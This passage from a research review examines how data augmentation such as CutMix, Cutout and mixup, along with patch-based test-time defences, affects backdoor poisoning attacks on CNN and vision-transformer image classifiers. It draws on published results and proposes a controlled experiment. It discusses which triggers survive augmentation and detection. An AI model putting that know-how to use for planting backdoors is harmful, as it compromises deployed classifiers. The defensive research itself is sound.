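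*Provable Benefit of Cutout and CutMix for Feature Learning* (Oh and Yun, 2024) analyses a two-layer CNN that sorts artificial images into two classes. In each image, one patch contains a useful feature, which may be common, rare or extremely rare, and the other patches contain noise. The paper proves that, under its assumptions, ordinary training learns only the common features and otherwise memorises noise, while Cutout also learns the rare features and CutMix learns all of them. The network trained with CutMix responds almost equally strongly to every patch of an image. If real networks behave this way, a small trigger would have trouble outweighing the rest of the picture.

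But the theory could also mean that CutMix helps the attacker. A trigger on a small share of the training images is a rare feature that predicts the label, so CutMix might help a network learn it. Even if the network gave the trigger little weight, the attack could still work if the attacker made the trigger larger at test time. Oh and Yun didn't study backdoors, and each of their images contains only one useful feature, whereas an image of a truck with a trigger added contains both the truck and the trigger.

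### When augmentation imitates the trigger

Augmentation can also weaken the link between trigger and label by adding trigger-like patterns to clean images, which keep their correct labels. This may explain a result in *Neural Attention Distillation*, where further training with Cutout, using 3×3 holes, cut the ASR of BadNets from 100% to 28%. Training on many correctly labeled images with small squares plausibly taught the network that such squares don't predict the class. Hiding the trigger can't have been the main cause, because a randomly placed 3×3 hole would overlap a 3×3 corner trigger in fewer than 2% of images.

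The same reasoning applies to triggers that are ordinary image changes. Random contrast changes would give many correctly labelled clean images a brightness variance close to the one Liu and colleagues use as the INK trigger, so they should weaken this attack more than flips do. WaNet's original training already includes randomly warped images with correct labels, so a victim who augments with random warps might not weaken the attack much.

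### Image-wide triggers

A crop removes only a small part of an image-wide trigger. Even the largest shift, 4 pixels both horizontally and vertically, keeps 77% of the image. SIG's stripes stay vertical and keep their width after a shift or a flip, so a network should still be able to learn them. A flip changes an overlay or a warp more, because it gives the network a mirrored version to learn as well.

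However, covering the whole image doesn't by itself make a trigger robust to such changes. Li and colleagues also tested a computed noise pattern as a fixed trigger. Flipping the test images cut its ASR on ResNet-34 from 100% to 0.7%, and shrinking them by 4 pixels cut it to 6.2%. As with the small square, the network probably has to be trained on moved or mirrored copies for the trigger to keep working.

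Luo, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Enhancing Clean Label Backdoor Attack with Two-phase Specific Triggers*, compared clean-label attacks on a ten-class subset of ImageNet. They report that rotation, cropping and flipping during training weakened a fixed patch more than image-wide triggers, some of which became stronger. This agrees with the prediction, but their patch attack was already weak. Its ASR in their main comparison was only 15%, against 95–99% for their own image-wide triggers.

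CutMix affects an image-wide trigger much as mixup affects a patch. If an altered bird is the base image and keeps 70% of its area, it keeps 70% of the trigger and 70% of the label. If it is the donor, the pasted piece carries its share of the trigger. Every piece of an altered bird contains part of the trigger, so CutMix loses the advantage it had against patches. It might still weaken a trigger whose parts have to appear together, such as a cartoon overlay, more than a repetitive one, such as stripes or a checkerboard. Zhu and colleagues tested Blended with CutMix only as part of their larger defence, so the low ASR there can't be attributed to CutMix.

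Blur weakens fine triggers more than broad ones. Averaging each pixel with its eight neighbours leaves a one-pixel checkerboard with only a ninth of its strength, because the light and dark pixels nearly cancel out. SIG's stripes, with six waves across a 32-pixel image, would keep about 59% of their strength, and a broad overlay would keep almost all of it. *Input-Aware Dynamic Backdoor Attack* (2020) cites earlier work suggesting that smoothing and reducing the range of colours may disable triggers made of small pixel changes. These are test-time transformations, though, and a network trained on blurred images might learn the blurred trigger.

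Colour changes and noise seem to do little to weaken a high-contrast patch trigger, at least at test time. Li and colleagues changed the hue, contrast, brightness and saturation of triggered images, and BadNets' ASR stayed at 100% each time. It also stayed at 100% under random noise strong enough to reduce ResNet-34's clean accuracy to 36%. But WaNet and LIRA lost much of their ASR to noise in tests by Liu and colleagues.

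### Predictions and measurements

The table compares these predictions with measured results. It includes only augmentation used while a network was learning the backdoor, not test-time transformations or attempts to remove an existing backdoor. A dash means none of the experiments covered so far tested that augmentation alone against that kind of trigger.

| Augmentation | Small patch, predicted | Small patch, measured | Image-wide trigger, predicted | Image-wide trigger, measured |
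|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crops and flips | Corner patch needs more poison; four-corner trigger survives | One-corner clean-label attack nearly useless, four-corner attack stronger (Turner and colleagues); dirty-label BadNets still works (Zhu and colleagues) | Small effect | Dirty-label Blended and WaNet still work (Zhu and colleagues); clean-label triggers weakened less than a patch, or strengthened (Luo and colleagues) |
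| Mixup | Small effect | No effect with the whole class altered, ASR about halved with a tenth altered (Borgnia and colleagues) | Small effect unless the trigger becomes too faint | — |
| CutMix | Large effect | Large fall in ASR in both settings (Borgnia and colleagues) | Small effect, perhaps larger for overlays | — |
| Cutout | Small effect unless the holes resemble the trigger | — | Small effect | — |
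| Colour changes | Small effect on high-contrast patches | — | Large effect if the trigger is itself a colour or contrast change | — |
| Blur or compression | Small effect on solid squares | — | Large effect on fine patterns, small on broad ones | JPEG compression about doubled the poison needed (Hammoud and Ghanem) |

Some of the evidence fits these predictions poorly. Mixup's effect at the lower poisoning rate was larger than predicted. The random combinations of augmentations in *A Robust Attack* also weakened Blended and SIG, although most single augmentations should have little effect on image-wide triggers. Several small effects may have added up, or one augmentation may have caused most of the reduction.

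## Whether augmentation affects CNNs and transformers differently

There is little direct evidence on whether augmentation protects CNNs and transformers differently. In the closest experiment, from 2023, a form of CutMix reduced the ASR of a patch trigger by 82–86% in both ResNet-18 and ViT-B. This is weak evidence against a large difference, at least for this augmentation and this kind of trigger. The two families do respond differently when a defender deletes or shuffles pieces of a test image, but similar changes during training may have quite different effects. No published experiment appears to vary architecture, augmentation and trigger together.

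### Why architecture and augmentation usually change together

A CNN applies the same filters at every position, whereas a ViT has to learn from its training data that a bird looks the same wherever it appears. Augmentation partly makes up for a shortage of training images.

Touvron, Cord and colleagues (2020), in *Training data-efficient image transformers & distillation through attention*, introduced DeiT and measured how much it depends on its training recipe. The full recipe includes RandAugment, mixup, CutMix and random erasing, which overwrites a random rectangle much as Cutout does. DeiT-B reached 81.8% clean accuracy on ImageNet with the full recipe, and between 75.8% and 81.2% in five variants that removed or replaced parts of the augmentation.

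How much a ViT depends on augmentation varies with the amount of training data. In *How to train your ViT?*, Steiner, Kolesnikov and colleagues (2021) trained ViTs of several sizes with 28 combinations of augmentation and regularization (methods such as dropout that limit overfitting). On ImageNet-1K, every kind of augmentation or regularization helped, and the best combinations raised accuracy about as much as ten times more training images would have. On ImageNet-21k, which is about ten times larger, the same methods lowered accuracy for all but the largest models unless the researchers also trained for longer. Augmentation also didn't help when they fine-tuned pretrained ViTs on two smaller datasets. Neither study ran the same tests on an ordinary CNN, so they don't show how much more a ViT depends on augmentation than a CNN does.

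Differences in training augmentation could bias a backdoor comparison between CNNs and transformers in either direction. If CutMix weakens the trigger, a DeiT trained with its usual recipe, which includes CutMix, will seem more resistant than it is when compared with a ResNet trained with only crops and flips. But someone who fine-tunes a pretrained ViT has less reason to use strong augmentation, and without it the ViT would lose that protection.

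*A Comparative Evaluation of Accuracy-Robustness Trade-offs in Modern Image Data Augmentation Methods*, a bachelor's thesis (Gong, 2026), reports more recent figures from testing the same augmentations on CNNs and transformers without any attack.

| Augmentation | ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 (%) | ViT-B, CIFAR-10 (%) | ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 (%) | ViT-B, CIFAR-100 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crops and flips | 84.6 | 97.8 | 58.8 | 87.3 |
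| RandAugment | 85.4 | 98.1 | 60.1 | 87.7 |
| Mixup | 84.3 | 98.1 | 60.7 | 88.4 |
| CutMix | 82.0 | 98.3 | 60.0 | 88.5 |

On CIFAR-10, CutMix was the worst of the four for ResNet-18 and the best for ViT-B, but on CIFAR-100 it raised the accuracy of both networks by about 1.2 points. The CIFAR-10 result may reflect this particular ResNet-18 more than CNNs in general, since Schwarzschild and colleagues reached 95.0% with the same architecture and ordinary augmentation. Gong also trained ResNet-18 for 100 epochs and ViT-B for 30, and chose the learning rates using only crops and flips. ViT-B's accuracy suggests it started from pretrained weights. The thesis is therefore better evidence that augmentation rankings can change between set-ups than that architecture causes the change.

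### Five networks with the same training regime

*Defending Backdoor Attacks on Vision Transformer via Patch Processing*, by Doan and colleagues, avoids some of these problems. It compares ViT and DeiT with the CNNs VGG11, ResNet18 and BiT (Big Transfer, a ResNet designed for large-scale pretraining). The researchers fine-tuned all five on poisoned data, starting from weights pretrained on ImageNet-21k. The attacks used dirty labels and altered less than 10% of the training images. Each cell below gives clean accuracy, then ASR, in percent.

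| Attack | Dataset | ViT | DeiT | VGG11 | ResNet18 | BiT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | CIFAR-10 | 98.9 / 98.5 | 98.8 / 97.8 | 93.4 / 97.0 | 96.8 / 97.2 | 98.5 / 97.1 |
| BadNets | GTSRB | 98.7 / 96.5 | 98.6 / 95.6 | 98.1 / 91.2 | 98.9 / 94.3 | 98.7 / 94.8 |
| BadNets | Tiny ImageNet | 86.5 / 98.0 | 87.8 / 95.8 | 61.9 / 88.6 | 68.7 / 96.2 | 81.0 / 96.9 |
| WaNet | CIFAR-10 | 97.9 / 100.0 | 97.9 / 100.0 | 95.1 / 99.7 | 96.3 / 99.9 | 97.9 / 100.0 |
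| WaNet | GTSRB | 99.1 / 99.7 | 97.6 / 98.3 | 98.8 / 99.5 | 99.3 / 99.7 | 99.2 / 100.0 |
| WaNet | Tiny ImageNet | 77.5 / 100.0 | 83.9 / 98.5 | 65.0 / 99.2 | 68.2 / 100.0 | 75.9 / 100.0 |

With BadNets, ViT had the highest ASR on every dataset, but its lead over the best CNN was only 1 to 2 points. DeiT was below both ResNet18 and BiT on Tiny ImageNet. With WaNet, almost every ASR was close to 100%. All five networks are therefore easy to backdoor at this poisoning rate, but the results can't be used to rank them.

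### Deleting patches from test images

Doan and colleagues then changed the test images in two ways and recorded how often each network's prediction stayed the same. The first, PatchDrop, divides an image into a square grid and deletes the content of randomly chosen cells. The paper plots most of these results as curves without giving the numbers.

On CIFAR-10 and traffic signs, ViT's clean accuracy fell only slightly even when nearly half the image was missing, while the three CNNs lost much more. ViT's accuracy fell further on Tiny ImageNet. The ASR of BadNets, by contrast, fell considerably on ViT after a small loss of content but held up better on the CNNs. In several experiments, the CNNs' ASR rose again as more cells disappeared.

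PatchDrop exposes a patch trigger because the trigger is all in one place. Suppose it fits inside one cell of an 8×8 grid. Deleting 6 of the 64 cells removes the trigger about 9% of the time, and the network then usually returns the true class. Over 20 random deletions, the chance of removing the trigger at least once is

1 − (58 ÷ 64)²⁰ ≈ 86%

Classifying a clean image doesn't depend on any single part of it the way a backdoor depends on its trigger. If a network can still classify images with missing pieces, as ViT mostly could, removing pieces changes its prediction for a triggered image but not for a clean one.

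This doesn't explain why the CNNs' ASR held up better, because random deletion removes the trigger equally often whatever the architecture. Doan and colleagues suggest that CNNs, like backdoors, rely on smaller regions of the image than ViTs do. That could explain the CNNs' loss of clean accuracy, but not why their ASR sometimes rose. A CNN may respond to the sharp edges of the deleted cells as it does to the square trigger, or it may return the target class when it can recognise little else. Testing unpoisoned networks on the same damaged images would help to separate these explanations.

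### Shuffling patches

The second transformation, PatchShuffle, cuts the image into the same kind of grid and puts all the pieces back in random order, which scrambles the objects. Doan and colleagues report this test for image-wide triggers, mainly ReFool, which adds a faint reflection like one in a photo taken through glass.

The paper's introduction describes PatchShuffle as a way to mitigate image-wide triggers, but shuffling did not disable them in ViT. Clean accuracy fell sharply while the attack success rate dropped only slightly, across many piece sizes and all three datasets. Shuffling exposes the backdoor because the trigger survives it, and a prediction that stays the same after the object is scrambled probably depends on something other than the object.

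The trigger can survive shuffling because every piece contains part of the reflection. A ViT also processes an image in patches, so if the shuffled pieces line up with those patches, only the position of each patch changes, not its content. This alignment can't be the whole explanation, since the trigger also survived when the pieces didn't line up.

Shuffling lowered clean accuracy less and ASR more in the CNNs than in the transformers, so the gap between the two measures was smaller in the CNNs. Shuffling creates artificial edges where the pieces meet, and a CNN's filters pass over these edges. This may disturb a faint trigger, although the paper doesn't test this. PatchDrop showed no consistent difference between CNNs and transformers for image-wide triggers, because deleting some cells leaves most of the trigger in place.

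### Using both tests to detect triggers

Doan and colleagues combined the two transformations into a detector. For each test image x, they apply each transformation several times and count the changed answers:

F(x) = number of trials in which f(R(x)) ≠ f(x)

Here f is the network and R the random transformation. The detector's thresholds are set using fewer than 1,000 clean images. It flags an image if the network's answer changes more often under PatchDrop than it does for 90% of clean images, which suggests a patch trigger. It also flags an image if the answer changes less often under PatchShuffle than it does for 90% of clean images, which suggests an image-wide trigger. Each cell below gives the percentage of triggered images flagged, then the percentage of clean images wrongly flagged.

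| Attack | Dataset | ViT | DeiT | VGG11 | ResNet18 | BiT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | CIFAR-10 | 90 / 1 | 92 / 4 | 88 / 37 | 89 / 11 | 90 / 12 |
| BadNets | GTSRB | 95 / 1 | 94 / 2 | 20 / 19 | 94 / 10 | 94 / 7 |
| BadNets | Tiny ImageNet | 96 / 35 | 96 / 35 | 81 / 79 | 99 / 44 | 99 / 57 |
| ReFool | CIFAR-10 | 90 / 17 | 67 / 19 | 18 / 17 | 49 / 11 | 79 / 33 |
| ReFool | GTSRB | 84 / 4 | 84 / 6 | 80 / 2 | 80 / 3 | 83 / 8 |
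| ReFool | Tiny ImageNet | 91 / 12 | 85 / 15 | 70 / 3 | 12 / 4 | 5 / 1 |

With BadNets, the detector found triggered images about as well in ResNet18 and BiT as in the transformers, but it wrongly flagged more clean ones. The paper says that less than 3% of clean images are wrongly flagged in ViTs, but its results for Tiny ImageNet give about 35%. With ReFool, the detector worked much better on the transformers for Tiny ImageNet, but barely better for traffic signs.

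The researchers also used the method to remove suspicious images from a training set poisoned with a patch trigger, then retrained the networks. In both families, the ASR fell to about the level of a network without a backdoor. Clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell by 4.5 points for ResNet18 and hardly at all for the transformers, probably because the filter had discarded more good images for the CNN.

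PatchDrop and PatchShuffle are still used as test-time defences. *BadViM* (2025), for example, tests its attack on Vision Mamba against both. Vision Mamba is a newer family of classifiers whose main operation is neither convolution nor attention.

### Why these results may not carry over to training

The flipping experiments by Li and colleagues showed that a change that stops a backdoor at test time can make the backdoor more robust when used in training. So we can't conclude from PatchDrop's resemblance to Cutout that Cutout would protect ViTs better than CNNs.

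*Defending Against Patch-based Backdoor Attacks on Self-Supervised Learning* (2023) gives a more direct reason for caution. In self-supervised learning, a network first learns features from unlabelled images, typically by matching augmented versions of the same image. Experimenters then train a final layer on a small labelled set. The study poisoned only the unlabelled images.

They trained ViT-B with several variants of i-CutMix, a version of CutMix for unlabelled images that adjusts the training objective, rather than the label, according to the pasted area. With one target class, the ASR was about 28.5% without i-CutMix and 5.4% with it. Pasting a black box instead, which is essentially Cutout, left the ASR at 26.9%, and pasting a box of random noise left it at 29.9%. Hiding parts of the image during training therefore had almost no effect, although PatchDrop had greatly weakened patch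 triggers in ViTs at test time. The training methods and triggers differ, so the comparison isn't exact, but it is good evidence against assuming that hiding parts of an image has the same effect during training as at test time.

The result also supports the explanation that CutMix works mainly by pasting in pieces of other images, rather than by damaging the trigger. Pasting real image pieces without the adjusted objective lowered the ASR even further, to 2.1%, but lost most of the gain in clean accuracy.

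### The closest test of both families

The same study trained ResNet-18 and ViT-B with and without i-CutMix on a 100-class subset of ImageNet with about 127,000 training images. The trigger was a 50×50-pixel patch, about 5% of the image, pasted at a random position on images of the target class. Poisoning 0.5% of the whole training set meant altering half of the images in that class. MoCo and BYOL are self-supervised training methods. The figures are averages over ten target classes.

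| Network | Training method | Poisoning rate (%) | Clean accuracy, without / with i-CutMix (%) | ASR, without / with i-CutMix (%) | Share of ASR remaining (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | MoCo-v3 | 0.5 | 70.6 / 75.6 | 34.5 / 4.9 | 14 |
| ViT-B | MoCo-v3 | 1.0 | 70.7 / 75.5 | 51.2 / 8.8 | 17 |
| ResNet-18 | MoCo-v2 | 0.5 | 50.0 / 55.4 | 14.2 / 2.5 | 18 |
| ResNet-18 | BYOL | 0.5 | 66.5 / 67.0 | 42.0 / 7.4 | 18 |

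The relative reduction was similar in every row. The absolute reduction ranged from 12 to 42 percentage points, mostly because the attacks had different success rates to begin with. The two ResNet-18 rows differ from each other more than the BYOL row differs from the ViT-B row, so the training method seems to matter at least as much as the architecture. These results make it unlikely that CutMix's protection against patches is specific to CNNs, which was a real possibility because Borgnia and colleagues had tested it only on ResNet-18.

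The experiment still isn't a clean comparison of CNNs and transformers. ResNet-18 and ViT-B differ greatly in size and were never trained the same way, and the study tested only one kind of trigger. There was also some sign of a difference inside the networks. i-CutMix reduced how strongly single patches from clean images could change the output by 71% in ResNet-18 and 45% in ViT-B. It is unclear why this gap did not produce a similar gap in ASR.

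Other systematic studies cover fewer of the factors. *Systematic Evaluation of Backdoor Data Poisoning Attacks on Image Classifiers* (2020) varied the architecture, the trigger and the poisoning strategy, but it predates vision transformers. Schwarzschild and colleagues found that augmentation weakened the hidden trigger attack, and that replacing the victim's small AlexNet with ResNet-18 cut the attack's success from 69% to as little as 18%. They made these changes separately, so the results can't show whether augmentation would have helped one network more than the other.

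It remains plausible that augmentation affects CNNs and transformers differently. *Backdoor Directions in Vision Transformers* notes that defences that work well on CNNs are much less effective on ViTs, and the same could be true of augmentation for some triggers.

### The missing experiment

A direct test would train every combination of the following:

| Factor | Choices | Number |
|---|---|---|
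| Architecture | ResNet-50, ConvNeXt-T, DeiT-S, Swin-T | 4 |
| Augmentation | none; crops and flips; crops and flips plus RandAugment, mixup or CutMix | 5 |
| Trigger | BadNets patch, Blended, SIG, WaNet | 4 |
| Poisoning rate | low, middle and high | 3 |
| Random seed | five repeats of each setting | 5 |

This makes 4 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 5 = 1,200 training runs. Another 100 runs on clean data would provide a control for each combination of architecture, augmentation and seed. The four networks are similar in size, and ConvNeXt-T and Swin-T mix features of CNNs and transformers.

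The experimenters could pretrain all four networks on 900 ImageNet classes with the same augmentation, then fine-tune all the weights on the other 100 classes with poisoned images. Pretraining should keep the transformers from failing when fine-tuned without augmentation. All four triggers should use dirty labels, so that SIG differs from the others only in its pattern. The experimenters could run a small pilot to find poisoning rates that avoid attack success rates close to 0% or 100%.

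This comparison tests for an interaction, meaning that the effect of augmentation depends on the architecture. Suppose that CutMix lowers the ASR of a patch trigger from 90% to 30% in CNNs and from 90% to 70% in transformers. The reductions are 60 and 20 points, so the interaction is 40 points. If the ASR fell by 60 points in both families, there would be no interaction, even if one family were more vulnerable both with and without augmentation. If the 40-point difference appeared with patches but not with overlays, the interaction would also depend on the trigger.

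Differences in starting ASR complicate this comparison, as the i-CutMix results show. The experimenters should report relative reductions as well as percentage points, and preferably estimate how much more poison each network needs under each augmentation to reach the same ASR. Precision is also limited with five seeds. If the ASR varies between seeds with a standard deviation of 10 points, each average has a standard error of about 4.5 points, and an interaction, which combines four averages, has one of about 9 points. The experimenters could therefore detect a 40-point interaction from a single comparison but could easily miss a 10-point one, unless the pattern recurred across triggers and poisoning rates.

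### Counting failed classifiers

An experiment of this size will almost certainly include some networks that train badly. Touvron and colleagues tested DeiT variants with different regularization and marked two of them, which reached only 4.3% and 3.4% clean accuracy, as not having trained well. If someone had poisoned those runs, the two networks might have ranked among the most robust in a table that reported only attack success rate.

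To prevent this, the experimenters should report clean accuracy and ASR together for every run, and compare clean accuracy with that of the matching control. They could decide in advance to count a run as failed if its clean accuracy is more than, say, 3 points below the best control for the same architecture. They should still publish failed runs, because an augmentation that often ruins training is a poor defence. Averaging a failed run with four good ones would hide both the failure and the true ASR of the others.

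Accuracy on triggered images is also worth reporting, because a network with a low ASR rarely gives the attacker's label but could still give other wrong labels. In the self-supervised study, ViT-B poisoned at the 0.5% rate had 46.9% accuracy on triggered images. i-CutMix lowered the ASR and also raised this accuracy to 72.2%, close to the 74.4% of an unpoisoned network trained the same way.
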